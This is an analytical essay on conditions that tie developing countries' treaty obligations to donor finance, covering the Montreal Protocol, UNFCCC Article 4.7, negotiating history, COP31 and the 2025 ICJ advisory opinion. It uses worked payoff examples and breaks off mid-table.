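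A government may also delay measures it would have taken anyway, because if it goes ahead at its own expense, it may have no extra cost left to claim. Meadows noted that developing countries wasted a lot of CFCs through poor maintenance and bad manufacturing, so some early reductions should have been cheap.

Suppose a programme to repair leaking refrigerators costs 10 and saves 14, for a net gain of 4 to the country. The government thinks there is an even chance that a fund will pay the 10 if it waits a year. Waiting is then worth 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, minus the cost of the delay. The government will therefore leave the refrigerators leaking for another year unless the delay costs more than 5.

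The Multilateral Fund covers only incremental costs, so it should not fund a programme that pays for itself. But to apply this rule, officials have to know what the country would have done without the fund, and the country has no reason to tell them. In *The Multilateral Fund and China's Compliance with the Montreal Protocol*, Zhao (2002) recommends directing the money to industries where manufacturers have little incentive of their own to meet the treaty's requirements. This would waste less of it on changes that manufacturers would have made anyway.

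### When honesty pays

In the earlier example, complying would cost a country 100 and bring it 20 in benefits from a healthier ozone layer, and donors had promised it 90. If the donors pay and the country complies, it ends with 20 − 100 + 90 = 10. If it takes the 90, does nothing and falsely claims that the finance was inadequate, it ends with 90, which is 80 more than it would get by complying.

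Now let the other parties catch a false plea with probability *p* and impose a penalty *F*. The plea is then worth 90 − *pF* on average, and honesty is at least as good when

90 − *pF* ≤ 10, or *pF* ≥ 80.

| Penalty | Chance of being caught | Average result of a false plea | Result of complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 90 | 10 |
| 90 (repaying the grant) | 50% | 45 | 10 |
| 200 | 25% | 40 | 10 |
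| 200 | 50% | −10 | 10 |

A penalty of 200 is enough to deter cheating if the chance of being caught is 50%. Without a penalty, honesty is never the better choice for a recipient, however good the inspectors are. Requiring cheats to repay the grant deters them only if the chance of catching them is at least 89%.

The Protocol's penalties were weak. Victor found that the Implementation Committee could discuss a case, publicise it and make recommendations to the parties. The parties had also listed tougher measures, but he judged that the list had no effect on behaviour. Donors were partly responsible. From 1990 the United States became less supportive of a strong compliance procedure because it feared being found in default on its own contributions. Some developing countries were also wary because they doubted they could comply.

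The example also supports their wariness. A penalty of 200 could fall on a country that really was not paid, if the other parties misjudge its complaint. With a 30% chance of non-payment, joining was worth 7 if an unpaid country was sure to be released. If the parties wrongly penalise a fraction *q* of honest complaints, and the penalised country still does nothing, joining is worth 7 − 0.3 × 200*q*, or 7 − 60*q*, which is negative once *q* exceeds about 12%. A penalty heavy enough to stop false pleas could therefore drive away the countries that the condition was meant to attract, unless the parties judge complaints well.

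### What limits the excuse

The calculation assumes that donors hand over the whole 90 at once. The Multilateral Fund pays by project, which limits how much a country can take before anyone notices. Suppose the Fund divides the work into ten equal parts, pays 9 for each, and checks each part before paying for the next. A country that cheats on the first part gets 9 and loses the later payments, so it would do better to finish the job and end with 10. Its most profitable way to cheat is to complete nine parts, for a net gain of 9, and then take the last payment without doing the work. That leaves it with 18, so cheating gains it 8 more than complying, compared with 80 more if donors paid all at once.

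Zhao found that paying project by project left major loopholes in China, and that the Fund did far better when it paid for a whole industrial sector at a time. This is plausible, since paying one factory to convert does not stop another from expanding. Zhao also concluded that countries should stay eligible for money only while they can show they are complying, which adds a donor-side condition to the recipient-side one.

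A country also has more to lose from a false plea when it will deal with the other parties again. The parties kept adding chemicals to the Protocol, and a country that cheated over one might lose help with the next. If each later bargain is worth 10, and exposure is certain to end them all, the country would have to lose eight of them to cancel a gain of 80. If paying in instalments has already cut the gain to 8, losing one is enough. Mauritania's quick response suggests that governments take the loss of future funding seriously, although that case involved only a duty to report figures.

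A country with no money to refit its factories and no engineers to do the work will miss its deadline whether or not the treaty gives it an excuse. Missed deadlines by themselves are therefore weak evidence that recipients used the condition as an excuse, and so are complaints about money, which may be true. To make their case, critics have to find recipients that were paid and could have complied but did not.

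## The case that the condition holds rich countries to their side

Many developing-country governments think the critics who accuse them of making excuses should blame rich countries instead. In their view, rich countries owe the money because they did most of the damage and because they promised to pay, so a donor that falls short has more to explain than a recipient that misses a target. IANS's *Developed countries must fulfil climate finance obligations* (2026) reports that at the COP31 climate conference, held in Turkey in November 2026, India called on developed countries to meet their obligations under Article 9.1 of the Paris Agreement. It also reports that India aligned itself with the G77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries in UN talks, and with the Like-Minded Developing Countries, a smaller group that includes China and Saudi Arabia.

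On this view, Article 4.7 of the climate convention describes cause and effect. A government with nobody to count its emissions cannot report them, even if it has signed a treaty requiring it to. The Asian-African Legal Consultative Committee (AALCC), through which governments in the two regions consult on international law, made a similar argument during the negotiations. In 1991 its secretariat warned that many developing countries lacked the means to compile an inventory of their emissions, and questioned the value of reports without substantive information.

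Supporters argue that the condition not only describes cause and effect but also puts pressure on donors, because donors are more likely to pay if they know that less will happen when they don't.

### How negotiators wrote Articles 4.3 and 4.7

The climate negotiations began in February 1991, eight months after the London ozone meeting. India brought a full draft convention to the second session, in Geneva that June. Rajan reports that Dasgupta, who led India's delegation, said developing countries could have no legal responsibility for corrective measures, "at least in the near future", but might consider feasible measures if developed countries paid the full incremental costs with new money.

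In Nairobi in September, India turned this into an offer. Developing countries could accept a "contractual and conditional commitment" to carry out specific projects that rich countries had paid for. They would be responsible for carrying out those projects properly, but the treaty would not cover their energy policies. This went further than the ozone treaty, under which a developing country has duties from the day it joins. Under India's scheme, it would have had no duty to limit emissions until it had agreed to a project and someone had paid for it.

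At the same session, developing countries as a group argued that their ability to meet their commitments would depend on finance and technology. Rajan writes that they were clearly drawing on the amended Montreal Protocol. They did so despite the American reservation in that treaty that its fund should set no precedent. Rich countries, who also wanted the other side to commit first, answered that transfers would depend on developing countries committing to implement their obligations.

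In December, 43 developing countries, including Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and Nigeria, submitted a joint text close to India's offer. They would "consider taking feasible measures" if developed countries met the full incremental costs. Rich countries replied that many such measures, such as energy efficiency, would help developing economies anyway and needed no compensation. In February 1992 the presidents of eight Amazonian states declared that developing countries could join the effort only if they were assured of the necessary money and technology.

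Developing countries were less united than these texts suggest. Small island states, which rising seas threaten most directly, wanted strong commitments from every country. Brazil and some other Latin American governments were ready to accept obligations, provided the obligations differed from those of rich countries.

The two sides also disagreed about who should hold the money. Developing countries wanted a separate fund under the parties' control, with compulsory contributions. Donors preferred the Global Environment Facility (GEF), a pilot programme with voluntary contributions that the World Bank and two UN agencies had just started. The choice affected the condition too, because it is much easier to show that a donor has defaulted on an assessed share than on a voluntary gift.

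The United States was again the most reluctant donor. Most members of the OECD, a group of industrialised countries, had agreed in December 1991 to provide new money, but at the February session the American delegation still denied that rich countries had any duty to help with incremental costs. The Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee's *Technical Review of the Consolidated Working Document* (1992) shows the range of positions by comparing the competing phrases still in the draft that month. The Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee (1992) adopted the final text on 9 May.

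| Issue | Competing positions in early 1992 | Convention as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to pay | Developed countries "shall commit" money, or "may provide" it "on a voluntary basis" | They "shall provide" it |
| Costs covered | "Full" or "agreed" incremental costs | "Agreed full incremental costs" |
| Each donor's share | An agreed scale of assessment, or none | No scale; a reference to "appropriate burden sharing" |
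| Who runs the mechanism | A separate climate fund, or the GEF | The GEF for an interim period, under the parties' guidance |
| Developing countries' reports | Conditional on new and additional money, or not | First report due within three years of the convention's entry into force for the country, or within three years of money becoming available |

Developing countries secured a rule that donors "shall" provide finance (Article 4.3) and a condition making how far developing countries carry out their own obligations depend on that finance (Article 4.7). Donors kept a say over which measures they would pay for, and none accepted a fixed share of the funding.

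It is uncertain how much India wanted the condition as leverage. In August 1991 its foreign ministry had suggested being flexible about rich countries' emissions if they settled on a weak convention, so long as India escaped unfair legal obligations. This looks more like self-protection than an attempt to hold others to account. The Convention on Biological Diversity, which opened for signature in June 1992, also has an almost identical clause in Article 20(4).

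### Why rich countries might owe the money

Developing countries gave most weight to the argument that rich countries were responsible for past harm. According to figures Rajan cites, the average American emitted 5.34 tons of carbon in 1989, the average Briton 2.72 and the average Indian 0.21. Dasgupta told the Geneva session that if everyone had emitted as little as people in developing countries, the world would not be facing global warming.

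The Centre for Science and Environment (CSE), a research group in Delhi, supplied much of the argument. It attacked a 1990 study by the World Resources Institute in Washington that counted only current emissions and so left out the past emissions of the countries that industrialised first. The study also credited countries, in proportion to their emissions, with the carbon that oceans and forests absorb, so the largest polluter got the most credit. CSE proposed dividing the global part of that natural capacity among countries by population. On this reasoning, rich countries have used more than their share of a resource that belongs to everyone, and climate finance is closer to compensation than to aid.

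Measuring responsibility per person split the developing countries, however. China supported the idea, but Saudi Arabia, which had a small population and high emissions, vigorously opposed it, and India dropped it after the December session. The United States denied that rich countries bore the main responsibility. It saw no reason to give poor countries money that they could borrow from banks at commercial rates.

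Donors find ability to pay easier to accept, since it involves no admission of guilt. In their December 1991 statement, OECD ministers acknowledged a responsibility based partly on "the technologies and financial resources they command". But if countries should pay because they are rich, some that were poor in 1992 should now pay too, and the convention's list of donors is out of date.

Developing countries also claimed a right to develop. CSE distinguished "survival" emissions, such as methane from rice fields and cattle, from "luxury" emissions, such as those from cars, and argued that cutting survival emissions harms people far more. The G77 warned that environmental standards suited to rich countries could impose unwarranted social and economic costs on poor ones. These arguments support asking less of poor countries even if the money arrives, and they underlie the second half of Article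 4.7, on poverty and development, but they do not by themselves show that rich countries owe poor ones a debt.

Fairness therefore gives fairly good reasons for rich countries to pay, but it is harder to justify making poor countries' obligations depend on that payment. A country that keeps emitting because a donor has defaulted harms the donor and also island states that owe it nothing. Supporters of the condition need to argue that poor countries have no better way to make donors pay.

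### What a default costs the payer

Poor countries have few other ways to make a rich one pay. They cannot take it to court under the climate convention unless it has agreed to be sued, and it is disputed whether failing to pay is even a legal breach. Trade sanctions by Bangladesh against the European Union would mostly hurt Bangladesh. Rich countries have more options, such as trade barriers. In 1991, the G77 was worried enough about climate-related trade barriers to ask for a rule against them. At COP31, developing countries complained about the EU's carbon border charge on imports, according to Chatterjee and Kung (2026) in *'Antalya Pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*.

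A poor country can withhold its own action. India's environment ministry made this calculation in a December 1991 note for the cabinet. It wrote that India's debts and the changed balance of power left the country less room to negotiate, but that the harm climate change would do to developed countries "may provide some leverage".

The earlier example shows how this could work. Complying costs the developing country 100 and brings it benefits worth 20, and donors have promised it 90. Assume that the donors together value its restraint at 150.

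| | Donors pay the 90 | Donors default |
|---|---|---|
| Duty does not depend on finance, and the country acts either way | 150 − 90 = 60 | 150 |
| Duty depends on finance, and the country acts only if paid | 150 − 90 = 60 | 0 |

Without the condition, donors can default, save 90 and still receive the 150. With it, defaulting saves them 90 but loses them 150, leaving them 60 worse off than if they had paid. The developing country's threat not to act unless it is paid is believable in this case, because acting without payment would leave it 80 worse off than doing nothing.

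Donors may doubt that the country will withhold its restraint if they default. If they put the chance at *w*, defaulting saves them 90 and loses them an average of 150*w*, so it is a mistake only when *w* is above 60%. A donor government that values the country's restraint at less than 90 will default even if it is certain the country will withhold it. The White House may have been close to that position in 1991, when officials influential on climate policy preferred to wait and see.

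The example also treats the donors as one. Suppose there are ten, each owing 9 and gaining 15 from the country's restraint. If one stops paying and the country does a tenth less, that donor saves 9 and loses only 1.5, because the other nine bear most of the loss. If the country stops acting, the defaulting donor loses 15 and would have done better to pay, but the nine that paid also lose 15 each. The phrase "the extent to which" in Article 4.7 suggests the proportional response, which is fairer to the donors that pay but a much weaker deterrent. Assessed shares would help, since the other donors could at least see which donors had not paid their share.

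### Whether the payers delivered

In 2009, developed countries set a goal of mobilising $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020, which they reached two years late. The COP31 presidency's draft of 16 November 2026, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), welcomed that they had exceeded the goal in 2022, 2023 and 2024 "by a growing margin". The draft also repeated the promise's original terms, which placed the money "in the context of meaningful mitigation actions and transparency on implementation". That phrase is a mild donor-side condition, so even the best-known climate finance goal had conditions in both directions.

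The next goal came at the 2024 conference in Baku, where developed countries agreed to "take the lead" in raising annual climate finance to $300 billion by 2035. Carbon Brief's *COP30: What does the Baku to Belem roadmap mean for climate finance?* describes this as far short of what developing countries had wanted. The Baku decision includes their figure, $1.3 trillion a year, only in a non-binding call on "all actors" to work towards it. A promise to take the lead is hard to enforce when others will also contribute to the total, because no country can say how much of any shortfall each donor is responsible for.

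Pledges then fell sharply. Donors usually announce several years of spending at a time, and nearly all of these commitments expired in 2025. Gabbatiss calculates that new pledges come to $11.7 billion a year in public finance, down from around $40 billion. Only five countries had made new multi-year pledges by November 2026, and the United Kingdom was the only major donor among them. Germany, France and Japan had not set out their plans. The United States, another of the largest contributors, has withdrawn from international climate efforts, and Gabbatiss expects no pledge from it.

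These figures count announcements, so they do not show that payments have already fallen by 70%. Some donors never announced their spending in advance, and Germany, France and Japan may still announce theirs. Direct public spending by donor governments has also made up only about a third of climate finance in recent years, with development banks and private investment supplying much of the rest. But donors' payments in 2024 were broadly in line with their previous round of pledges. NRDC's *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026* (2026) reports that total development aid also fell, by 8.5% in 2024 and by 23.3% in 2025, the largest one-year fall on record.

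The lack of pledges does harm even if the money arrives later. Hartzell argues in *Climate Finance Commitments Tracker* that forward-looking pledges give developing countries the confidence to invest more in reducing emissions.

COP31 did little to repair this. It ended on 22 November 2026, two days late, without its main political agreement, the "Antalya pact". According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the pact in the final hours. The EU had insisted that the text mention a transition away from fossil fuels. Many developing countries complained instead about the lack of progress on finance and the failure to decide on a proposed $120 billion target for helping poor countries adapt to climate change. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* lists climate finance among the issues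 governments agreed on, but Chatterjee and Kung, writing for the advocacy group Third World Network, call the outcomes weak and blame resistance from developed countries. *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* (Hong, 2026) reports that rich and poor countries remained divided over the scale and predictability of support in the talks on compensation for climate disasters.

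If the condition gave developing countries strong leverage, the year in which pledges collapsed should have been the time to use it. Yet Chatterjee and Kung report that many of them said in the closing session that they would have accepted the pact despite its weakness on finance. This is imperfect evidence, because the pact was already failing and they gave up nothing by saying so. Still, the party that Chatterjee and Kung describe as threatening to walk out was the EU, over fossil fuels.

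The record gives little support to the idea that Article 4.7 keeps donors to their promises. It has been in force since 1994, but it did not prevent the two-year delay or the fall in pledges. Donors did eventually pass $100 billion without a court forcing them to, probably partly because of pressure from developing countries. But developing countries can complain, embarrass donors and hold up negotiations without a treaty clause that makes their duties depend on finance, so it is hard to credit the clause with the result. Contributors also fell short under the ozone treaty, even though its Multilateral Fund assesses how much each should pay.

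### When withholding action hurts the country that withholds it

The main objection to using the condition as leverage is that a developing country that refuses to limit its emissions damages its own climate and that of other poor countries. Donors may therefore doubt the threat and withhold finance.

In the example, the country's own benefit from acting is only 20, so it does better by not acting unless it is paid. If that benefit were 110, with the cost still at 100, the country would gain 10 by acting even if nobody paid it. Donors who knew this could keep their money and still receive the 150. Often the country would take only some of the measures for its own reasons. If those are worth 80 to donors, a default puts only the remaining 70 at risk and saves 90, so donors default. The condition deters them only while the measures the country would take anyway are worth less than 60 to them.

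Rich countries made this argument about energy efficiency in 1991. A government that can save money on fuel, or clean the air in its cities, has little to gain by threatening not to. One reply is that donors should never have been asked to pay for such measures. They would owe less than 90 to a fund that covers only incremental costs, and a smaller threat could more easily enforce that smaller payment.

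Damage to their own climate also does little to restrain small emitters from carrying out the threat. Bangladesh's share of world emissions is so small that leaving its conditional measures undone would hardly change its own floods, and nearly all the harm would fall on other countries. The restraint is stronger for India and China, whose emissions are large enough to affect their own weather, and for developing countries acting together. But small countries acting alone have little leverage, because their emissions hardly affect donors either, so the countries with the most leverage are also the ones that would hurt themselves most by using it.

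The more serious difficulty is that the condition can harm other poor countries. The small island states saw this in 1991, when they asked every country to make commitments while India was refusing to make them. The division reappeared at COP31, where some island states and least developed countries joined the EU in demanding a text on fossil fuels, while the Like-Minded group, the Arab Group and the African Group opposed it. A defender of the condition can answer that the donors caused the problem by not paying, but that may not reassure an island state that is losing land.

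The threat can be credible even when a country is unwilling to hurt itself, because some governments cannot act without finance. A government that cannot borrow enough to replace a coal plant will keep it running even if it would prefer to close it. Its warning that the plant will stay open without finance is then both a prediction, as in the cause-and-effect reading of Article 4.7, and a source of leverage. But donors have to be able to tell that the government really cannot pay, and critics raise the same difficulty when they warn that governments could use the condition as an excuse.

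The condition gives developing countries almost no leverage over finance for adaptation, such as sea walls or drought-resistant crops. A country that left its coast undefended because donors had not paid would suffer nearly all the damage itself, and donors would lose little. Promises of adaptation finance have also been especially weak. IIED's *Putting pledges into practice* reports that the Adaptation Fund, which funds such projects in developing countries, has missed its target of $300 million a year since 2022 and attracted only $134.93 million at COP30. That conference also set a goal to "at least triple" adaptation finance by 2035. In *Why COP30's 'tripling adaptation finance' target is less ambitious than it seems*, Gabbatiss (2025) judged the goal weaker than it sounded. A year later, COP31 agreed that the Adaptation Fund's new board would keep a majority of members from developing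 countries, which lets them control how the Fund spends its money but gives them no way to make donors contribute.

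## Whether missing finance legally releases a developing country

Each of the three views of the recipient-side condition involves a different assumption about its legal effect. If the condition persuaded wary governments to join, it must have given them some protection in case the money did not come. Critics who call it a standing excuse assume that other parties have to accept the excuse. Those who value it as leverage assume that donors who fail to pay lose the right to complain. The treaties use the words "will depend", which lawyers can read in at least three ways.

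On the mildest reading, a clause linking obligations to finance is only a prediction that countries short of money and expertise will do less if help does not arrive. It changes no one's duties, so a country that misses a deadline has broken the treaty, even if others sympathise. The clause may instead give the country a defence. The country still has a duty to meet the deadline, but the other parties should not act against it if it missed the deadline because of inadequate finance. On the strongest reading, finance is a condition of the duty itself, like a deposit that a client must pay before a builder has to start work. Until the money arrives, the country has no duty to breach.

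How the finance clause is read also affects who has to prove what. If finance is a true condition, donors could complain only after showing that they had paid. If missing finance is a defence, the country has to show that it caused the failure. If the clause is only a prediction, the cause of the failure makes no legal difference.

### A defence under the Montreal Protocol

On its own, Article 5(5) of the Montreal Protocol could have any of these meanings, but the release procedure that follows it rules out two of them.

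In the text published by UNEP, a country that uses the procedure reports that it is "unable to implement" obligations under the Protocol. If missing finance had already cancelled those obligations, the country would have nothing to report, and it would make no sense to ask whether it had taken all practicable steps. Negotiators had also considered "subject to", the natural wording for a true condition, but dropped it.

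Reading Article 5(5) as a prediction about capacity doesn't fit either, because a prediction wouldn't have the legal effects the treaty provides. The parties must give Article 5(5) "due recognition" when they decide what to do, and the country's notice automatically stops anyone from invoking the non-compliance procedure.

Missing finance gives a developing country only a limited defence. The duty still applies, the country must have done what it could, and the parties decide the outcome by a vote that needs a majority of both developing countries and donors. Unlike a judge, who is expected to have no stake in the case, the donors help decide whether their own payments were adequate.

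Article 5(4), a neighbouring paragraph, supports this reading. A developing country that cannot buy enough of the controlled chemicals before its limits begin may also notify the Secretariat, and the parties again decide on "appropriate action". But the paragraph has no test of practicable steps and no pause. Negotiators evidently added both to deal with countries that would otherwise be in breach.

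The defence protects a country from a fairly lenient procedure. Under the non-compliance rules in UNEP's *Annex IV*, any party can report its own failure to comply if it has made its "best, bona fide efforts". The Implementation Committee then looks for an "amicable solution", and the parties may respond with assistance. The defence still has some value, because the parties can also issue cautions or suspend a country's rights and privileges under the treaty. The main advantage of the release procedure is that it puts the donors' performance before all the parties, whereas a country that reports itself under Annex IV asks a ten-member committee to examine its own performance.

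Article 5(7) pauses only the non-compliance procedure, so another government could in theory start a formal dispute in the meantime. It would use the separate dispute procedure under the Protocol's parent treaty, the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, and could complain of a breach because the duty still exists.

The Kigali amendment extended Article 5(5) to HFCs without changing the words "will depend upon", and it added the new limits to Article 5(6). The same defence therefore covers HFC cuts that run into the 2040s.

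### Whether donors have to pay into the Fund

In 1999 Duval examined whether a country breaches the Montreal Protocol if it fails to pay into the Multilateral Fund. The United States had argued that contributions were not a legal obligation. At their 1992 meeting in Copenhagen, the parties considered a list of situations that would count as non-compliance, including failure to pay. They did not adopt it, largely because they disagreed about whether contributions were binding.

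Duval thought the case for a binding duty to contribute was extremely strong. Article 10 provides that the Fund "shall be financed by contributions" from countries outside the Article 5 group, and the next sentence that contributions by others "shall be encouraged". The contrast makes little sense if the first group's payments are voluntary too. Developed countries had also accepted the UN scale of assessments and put the financial rules in the treaty itself, whereas many other agreements leave them to later decisions. At the 1995 meeting of the parties, several delegates said that countries that deliberately withheld contributions should face the non-compliance procedure.

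These are good arguments for a duty on donors as a group. They are less conclusive about how much each donor owes, because the sums come from budget decisions and the treaty contains no figure. The failure in Copenhagen also shows that the parties had not agreed on the stronger interpretation. A donor that refuses to pay anything probably breaks the Protocol, but it is less certain whether one that pays late or pays only part of its share does.

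A developing country can use the release procedure without showing that any donor breached its obligations. Article 5(6) refers to "inadequate implementation" of the articles on finance and technology, which can happen, for example, if the Fund's agencies take years to approve projects or private companies refuse to license a substitute chemical.

Whether contributions are an obligation matters more if the country wants to act against the donor. Any party can submit a complaint under Annex IV if it has evidence that another is failing to carry out its obligations, so unpaid contributions must count as such a failure. Even if they did, Duval doubted that developing countries would achieve much by complaining. The committee could only make recommendations, and strong measures would need the votes of donors, who had little desire to see another donor punished for arrears. Exposing non-payers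 at meetings and forming a bloc to resist tighter schedules seemed more promising.

### Suspending or leaving a treaty

A country might instead turn to the general law of treaties, most of which governments wrote down in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. This is separate from the ozone convention signed in the same city. Two of its articles can release a country from a treaty because of what other parties have done or because circumstances have changed.

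Article 60 deals with material breach, which includes violating a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose of the treaty". Duval argued that failing to pay assessed contributions meets this test, since several developing countries had refused to join until there was a fund. Even then, a country specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty only between itself and the country in default. The other parties can suspend it more widely only if they agree unanimously.

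Suspension between two countries is of little use in an ozone treaty. If India suspended its duties towards the United States alone, it would still owe every other party the same limit on CFCs, and it could not confine the ozone damage from its emissions to the United States. The right to suspend would therefore not let it produce any more CFCs.

Article 60 has a wider rule for treaties in which one party's breach "radically changes the position of every party", allowing any other party to suspend its own duties altogether. The usual example is disarmament, because a country that has given up its weapons is in danger as soon as a rival rearms. Non-payment by one donor among many would hardly have that effect on every party to the Protocol. A default by all the large donors might come closer, but developing countries would have to show that the whole bargain had collapsed. That would have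 been difficult in the Fund's early years, when, by Duval's figures, donors paid around 88% of their contributions for 1991 to 1995.

Article 62, on fundamental change of circumstances, applies only if the original circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. Duval thought that a failure to provide finance would meet both conditions, because developing countries had joined on the understanding that they would get help, and complying without it would be a far heavier burden.

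This seems too generous. Article 62 also requires that the parties did not foresee the change, but the parties to the Montreal Protocol foresaw missing finance and wrote a procedure for it. Courts have also been reluctant to accept the argument. In 1997 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, rejected Hungary's attempt to use it to end a treaty on dams on the Danube, even though Hungary's political system had changed and the project had become less profitable.

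If the argument succeeded, the country could withdraw from the Protocol, but the Protocol's own rules already allow that. A party may give notice four years after taking on its obligations, and its withdrawal takes effect a year later. It then faces the restrictions on trade with non-members, which Duval thought would make withdrawal unattractive by either route. The release procedure was the better choice because a country could use it and remain a member.

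### Why Article 4.7 stays open

Article 4.7 of the climate convention also uses the verb "depend", but no procedure follows that would clarify its meaning. There is some support for each of the three readings.

The phrase "the extent to which" in Article 4.7 suits a prediction, but the same sentence also provides that implementation "will take fully into account" the priority of fighting poverty, which is guidance on how governments should behave. If the first half is only a forecast, "will" has two meanings in one sentence. Rajamani (2016), an international lawyer who had advised the UNFCCC secretariat at the Paris talks, gives another reason to doubt the forecast reading. In *The 2015 Paris Agreement*, Rajamani found that some of the agreement's main articles merely offer context or reassurance, whereas the 1992 convention confines such material to its preamble. If that is right, Article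 4.7 should have some legal effect, since it appears among the convention's commitments.

The wording of Article 4.7 also supports reading it as a true condition, because it names the countries that must perform. Under Article 4.1, however, all parties "shall" draw up and carry out climate programmes, with no exception for missing finance. The negotiators also wrote an explicit financial trigger for developing countries' first reports in Article 12.5, and they could have used similar words in Article 4.7 if they had wanted the same result.

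Reading Article 4.7 as a defence reconciles it with Article 4.1, because the duty remains and missing finance excuses a failure to perform it. In 1992, however, the convention had no non-compliance procedure in which a country could raise that defence.

The ICJ did not decide whether a failure by donors to provide finance releases any country from its obligations when it gave its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, requested by the UN General Assembly. The Court confirmed that the duties in Article 4.1 bind every party. It also held that developed countries have a binding duty to provide finance under the Paris Agreement, which restates their duty under the convention. In its discussion of the climate treaties, it mentioned Article 4.7 only in a list of provisions that put the duty to cooperate into practice.

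The Court gave more guidance on how much donors owe. It acknowledged that the Paris Agreement sets no amount, but held that finance must be enough for the parties to achieve the agreement's goals, including its temperature goal. Relevant factors include what developed countries can afford and what developing countries need. Under the convention, adequacy is a question of good faith, judged case by case. Donors can therefore no longer argue convincingly that they alone decide the amount because no figure is specified.

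The Court's opinion distinguished between developing countries' obligations of conduct and their obligations of result. An obligation of conduct requires a country to use all the means at its disposal, and a country that does so has met the obligation even if it fails to achieve the aim. Lack of money therefore already reduces what a poor country must do under such an obligation, whatever Article 4.7 means. An obligation of result requires a specific outcome, such as publishing an inventory of emissions, so a government that cannot afford to count its emissions has more need of Article 4.7 as an excuse.

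The Court also found that, separately from the treaties, all countries have a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate under customary law, the unwritten law that grows out of states' consistent practice. Even if Article 4.7 were a true condition, a country released by it would still have to do what its own resources allowed. The Court accepted that a state may not be at fault if it lacks the resources to act on scientific information, but it ruled out using limited means to justify "undue delay or a general exemption".

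The Court's reasoning comes closest to treating missing finance as a defence, but it depends on what a country can do, whereas the recipient-side condition depends on what donors have done. A very poor country could therefore rely on the Court's reasoning even if donors had paid everything they promised, while a wealthy oil exporter that still counts as developing could not, even if it had received nothing.

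The Court also read the word "will" more strictly than some lawyers had. Article 4(3) of the Paris Agreement provides that each new national plan "will represent a progression" beyond the last. Rajamani had read this as a strong expectation but not a duty, because negotiators had considered "shall" and rejected it. The Court held that "will" was prescriptive there. That makes it a little harder to dismiss "will depend" in Article 4.7 of the UNFCCC as a forecast, though Article 4(3) sets a requirement for each country, while Article 4.7 describes how one group's performance relates to another's.

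An advisory opinion is not binding, and the judges differed on how far to take the principle that countries have "common but differentiated responsibilities". Rajamani (2026), in *Untangling the Gordian knot*, concludes that the Court settled that past emissions are a proper reason to ask more of some countries, but left the principle's legal status unresolved. Judge Xue would have treated the principle as directly applicable law, and Judge Sebutinde thought it should have produced additional obligations for developed countries. Neither position would by itself cancel a developing country's duties, but both would strengthen its argument that donors had defaulted.

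### What a conditional pledge binds a country to

The Paris Agreement does not distinguish between the conditional and unconditional parts of a nationally determined contribution (NDC), so the general rules on NDCs determine the legal effect of both. Article 4(2) requires countries to work towards their NDCs but not to achieve them. Rajamani reports that the EU and small island states wanted a duty to implement or achieve the NDC itself, but that the United States, China, India and others refused.

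The ICJ agreed that countries do not have to guarantee success. According to the United Nations text, they must make their best efforts, using measures "reasonably capable" of achieving their targets, and the standard is stringent because the danger is great.

A country must make a serious attempt to carry out the unconditional part of its plan whether or not any money arrives. The conditional part is the closest thing in the three treaties to a true condition. The country has promised to aim for the higher target only with support, so without support it has no duty to try. However, this condition comes from the country's own plan, and even if the support arrives in full, the country must make best efforts to reach the higher target but doesn't have to reach it.

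The opinion probably limits how much of its plan a country can label conditional. Each party must do its utmost to ensure that its plan reflects its "highest possible ambition", and the Court rejected the argument that countries have unlimited discretion over the content. A government that made an easily affordable measure conditional would arguably fall short of that standard. It might also fall short if it never applied for the support it said it needed, because funding it could get by asking is among the means at its disposal. No court has yet ruled on either point.

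Developing countries have a harder time showing who failed to support them. Rajamani points out that several of the agreement's clauses on support are in the passive voice. Article 4(5), for example, provides that support "shall be provided" without naming a provider, so it could come from development banks or private investors. Article 9 names developed countries as providers, but only as a group.

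### Weaker wording in newer treaties

In 1992, negotiators put almost identical clauses into the climate and biodiversity conventions, and they kept using versions of the condition in later treaties. The Stockholm Convention of 2001, which covers toxic chemicals that persist in the environment, such as DDT, keeps the words "will depend on" in Article 13(4). But it moves the clause on poverty into a separate sentence and adds that the parties should give due consideration to protecting health and the environment, which makes it harder for a government to justify not complying by citing poverty alone.

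The Minamata Convention of 2013, on mercury, contains the best example of a clause that merely predicts how finance will affect implementation. Article 13, on finance, first commits every party, rich or poor, to provide resources for its own national activities, within its capabilities. It then states that the "overall effectiveness of implementation" by developing countries "will be related to" the effective implementation of the article itself. A single country would find it difficult to build a defence on a statement about overall effectiveness.

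| Treaty provision | What is linked to finance | Linking words | Procedure for missing finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, Article 5(5) (1990) | Capacity to comply, and compliance | "will depend upon" | Notice, pause and vote |
| Climate convention, Article 4.7 (1992) | Extent of implementation | "will depend on" | None |
| Biodiversity Convention, Article 20(4) (1992) | Extent of implementation | "will depend on" | None |
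| Stockholm Convention, Article 13(4) (2001) | Extent of implementation | "will depend on" | None |
| Minamata Convention, Article 13 (2013) | Overall effectiveness of implementation | "will be related to" | None |
| Paris Agreement, Article 4(5) (2015) | Higher ambition | "will allow for" | None |

The wording in new treaties has therefore weakened since 1990. The most important loss was the procedure, which had disappeared by 1992, while the phrase "will depend on" was still in use in 2001. But governments renewed the strongest version at Kigali, a year after adopting the weakest in Paris. Donors may have been more comfortable with the condition in the Montreal Protocol because it had a working fund and rules on which costs the fund covered.

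### A fund with 60% of its pledges

An invented case shows how much the choice of reading can matter. Suppose a treaty requires a country to cut its use of a chemical from 1,000 tonnes to 650 by a certain date. The cut of 350 tonnes will cost $50 million, which a fund has agreed to cover. Donors have paid only 60% of their pledges, so the fund gives the country $30 million. If every dollar buys the same reduction, that is enough to cut 210 tonnes and bring the country down to 790. At the deadline it is still using 840 tonnes, which is 190 over the limit. Of that excess, 140 tonnes are due to the missing money and 50 to the country's own failings.

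| Reading | Limit that applies | Excess (tonnes) | Legal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 650 | 190 | The country is in breach; the others may be lenient but need not be |
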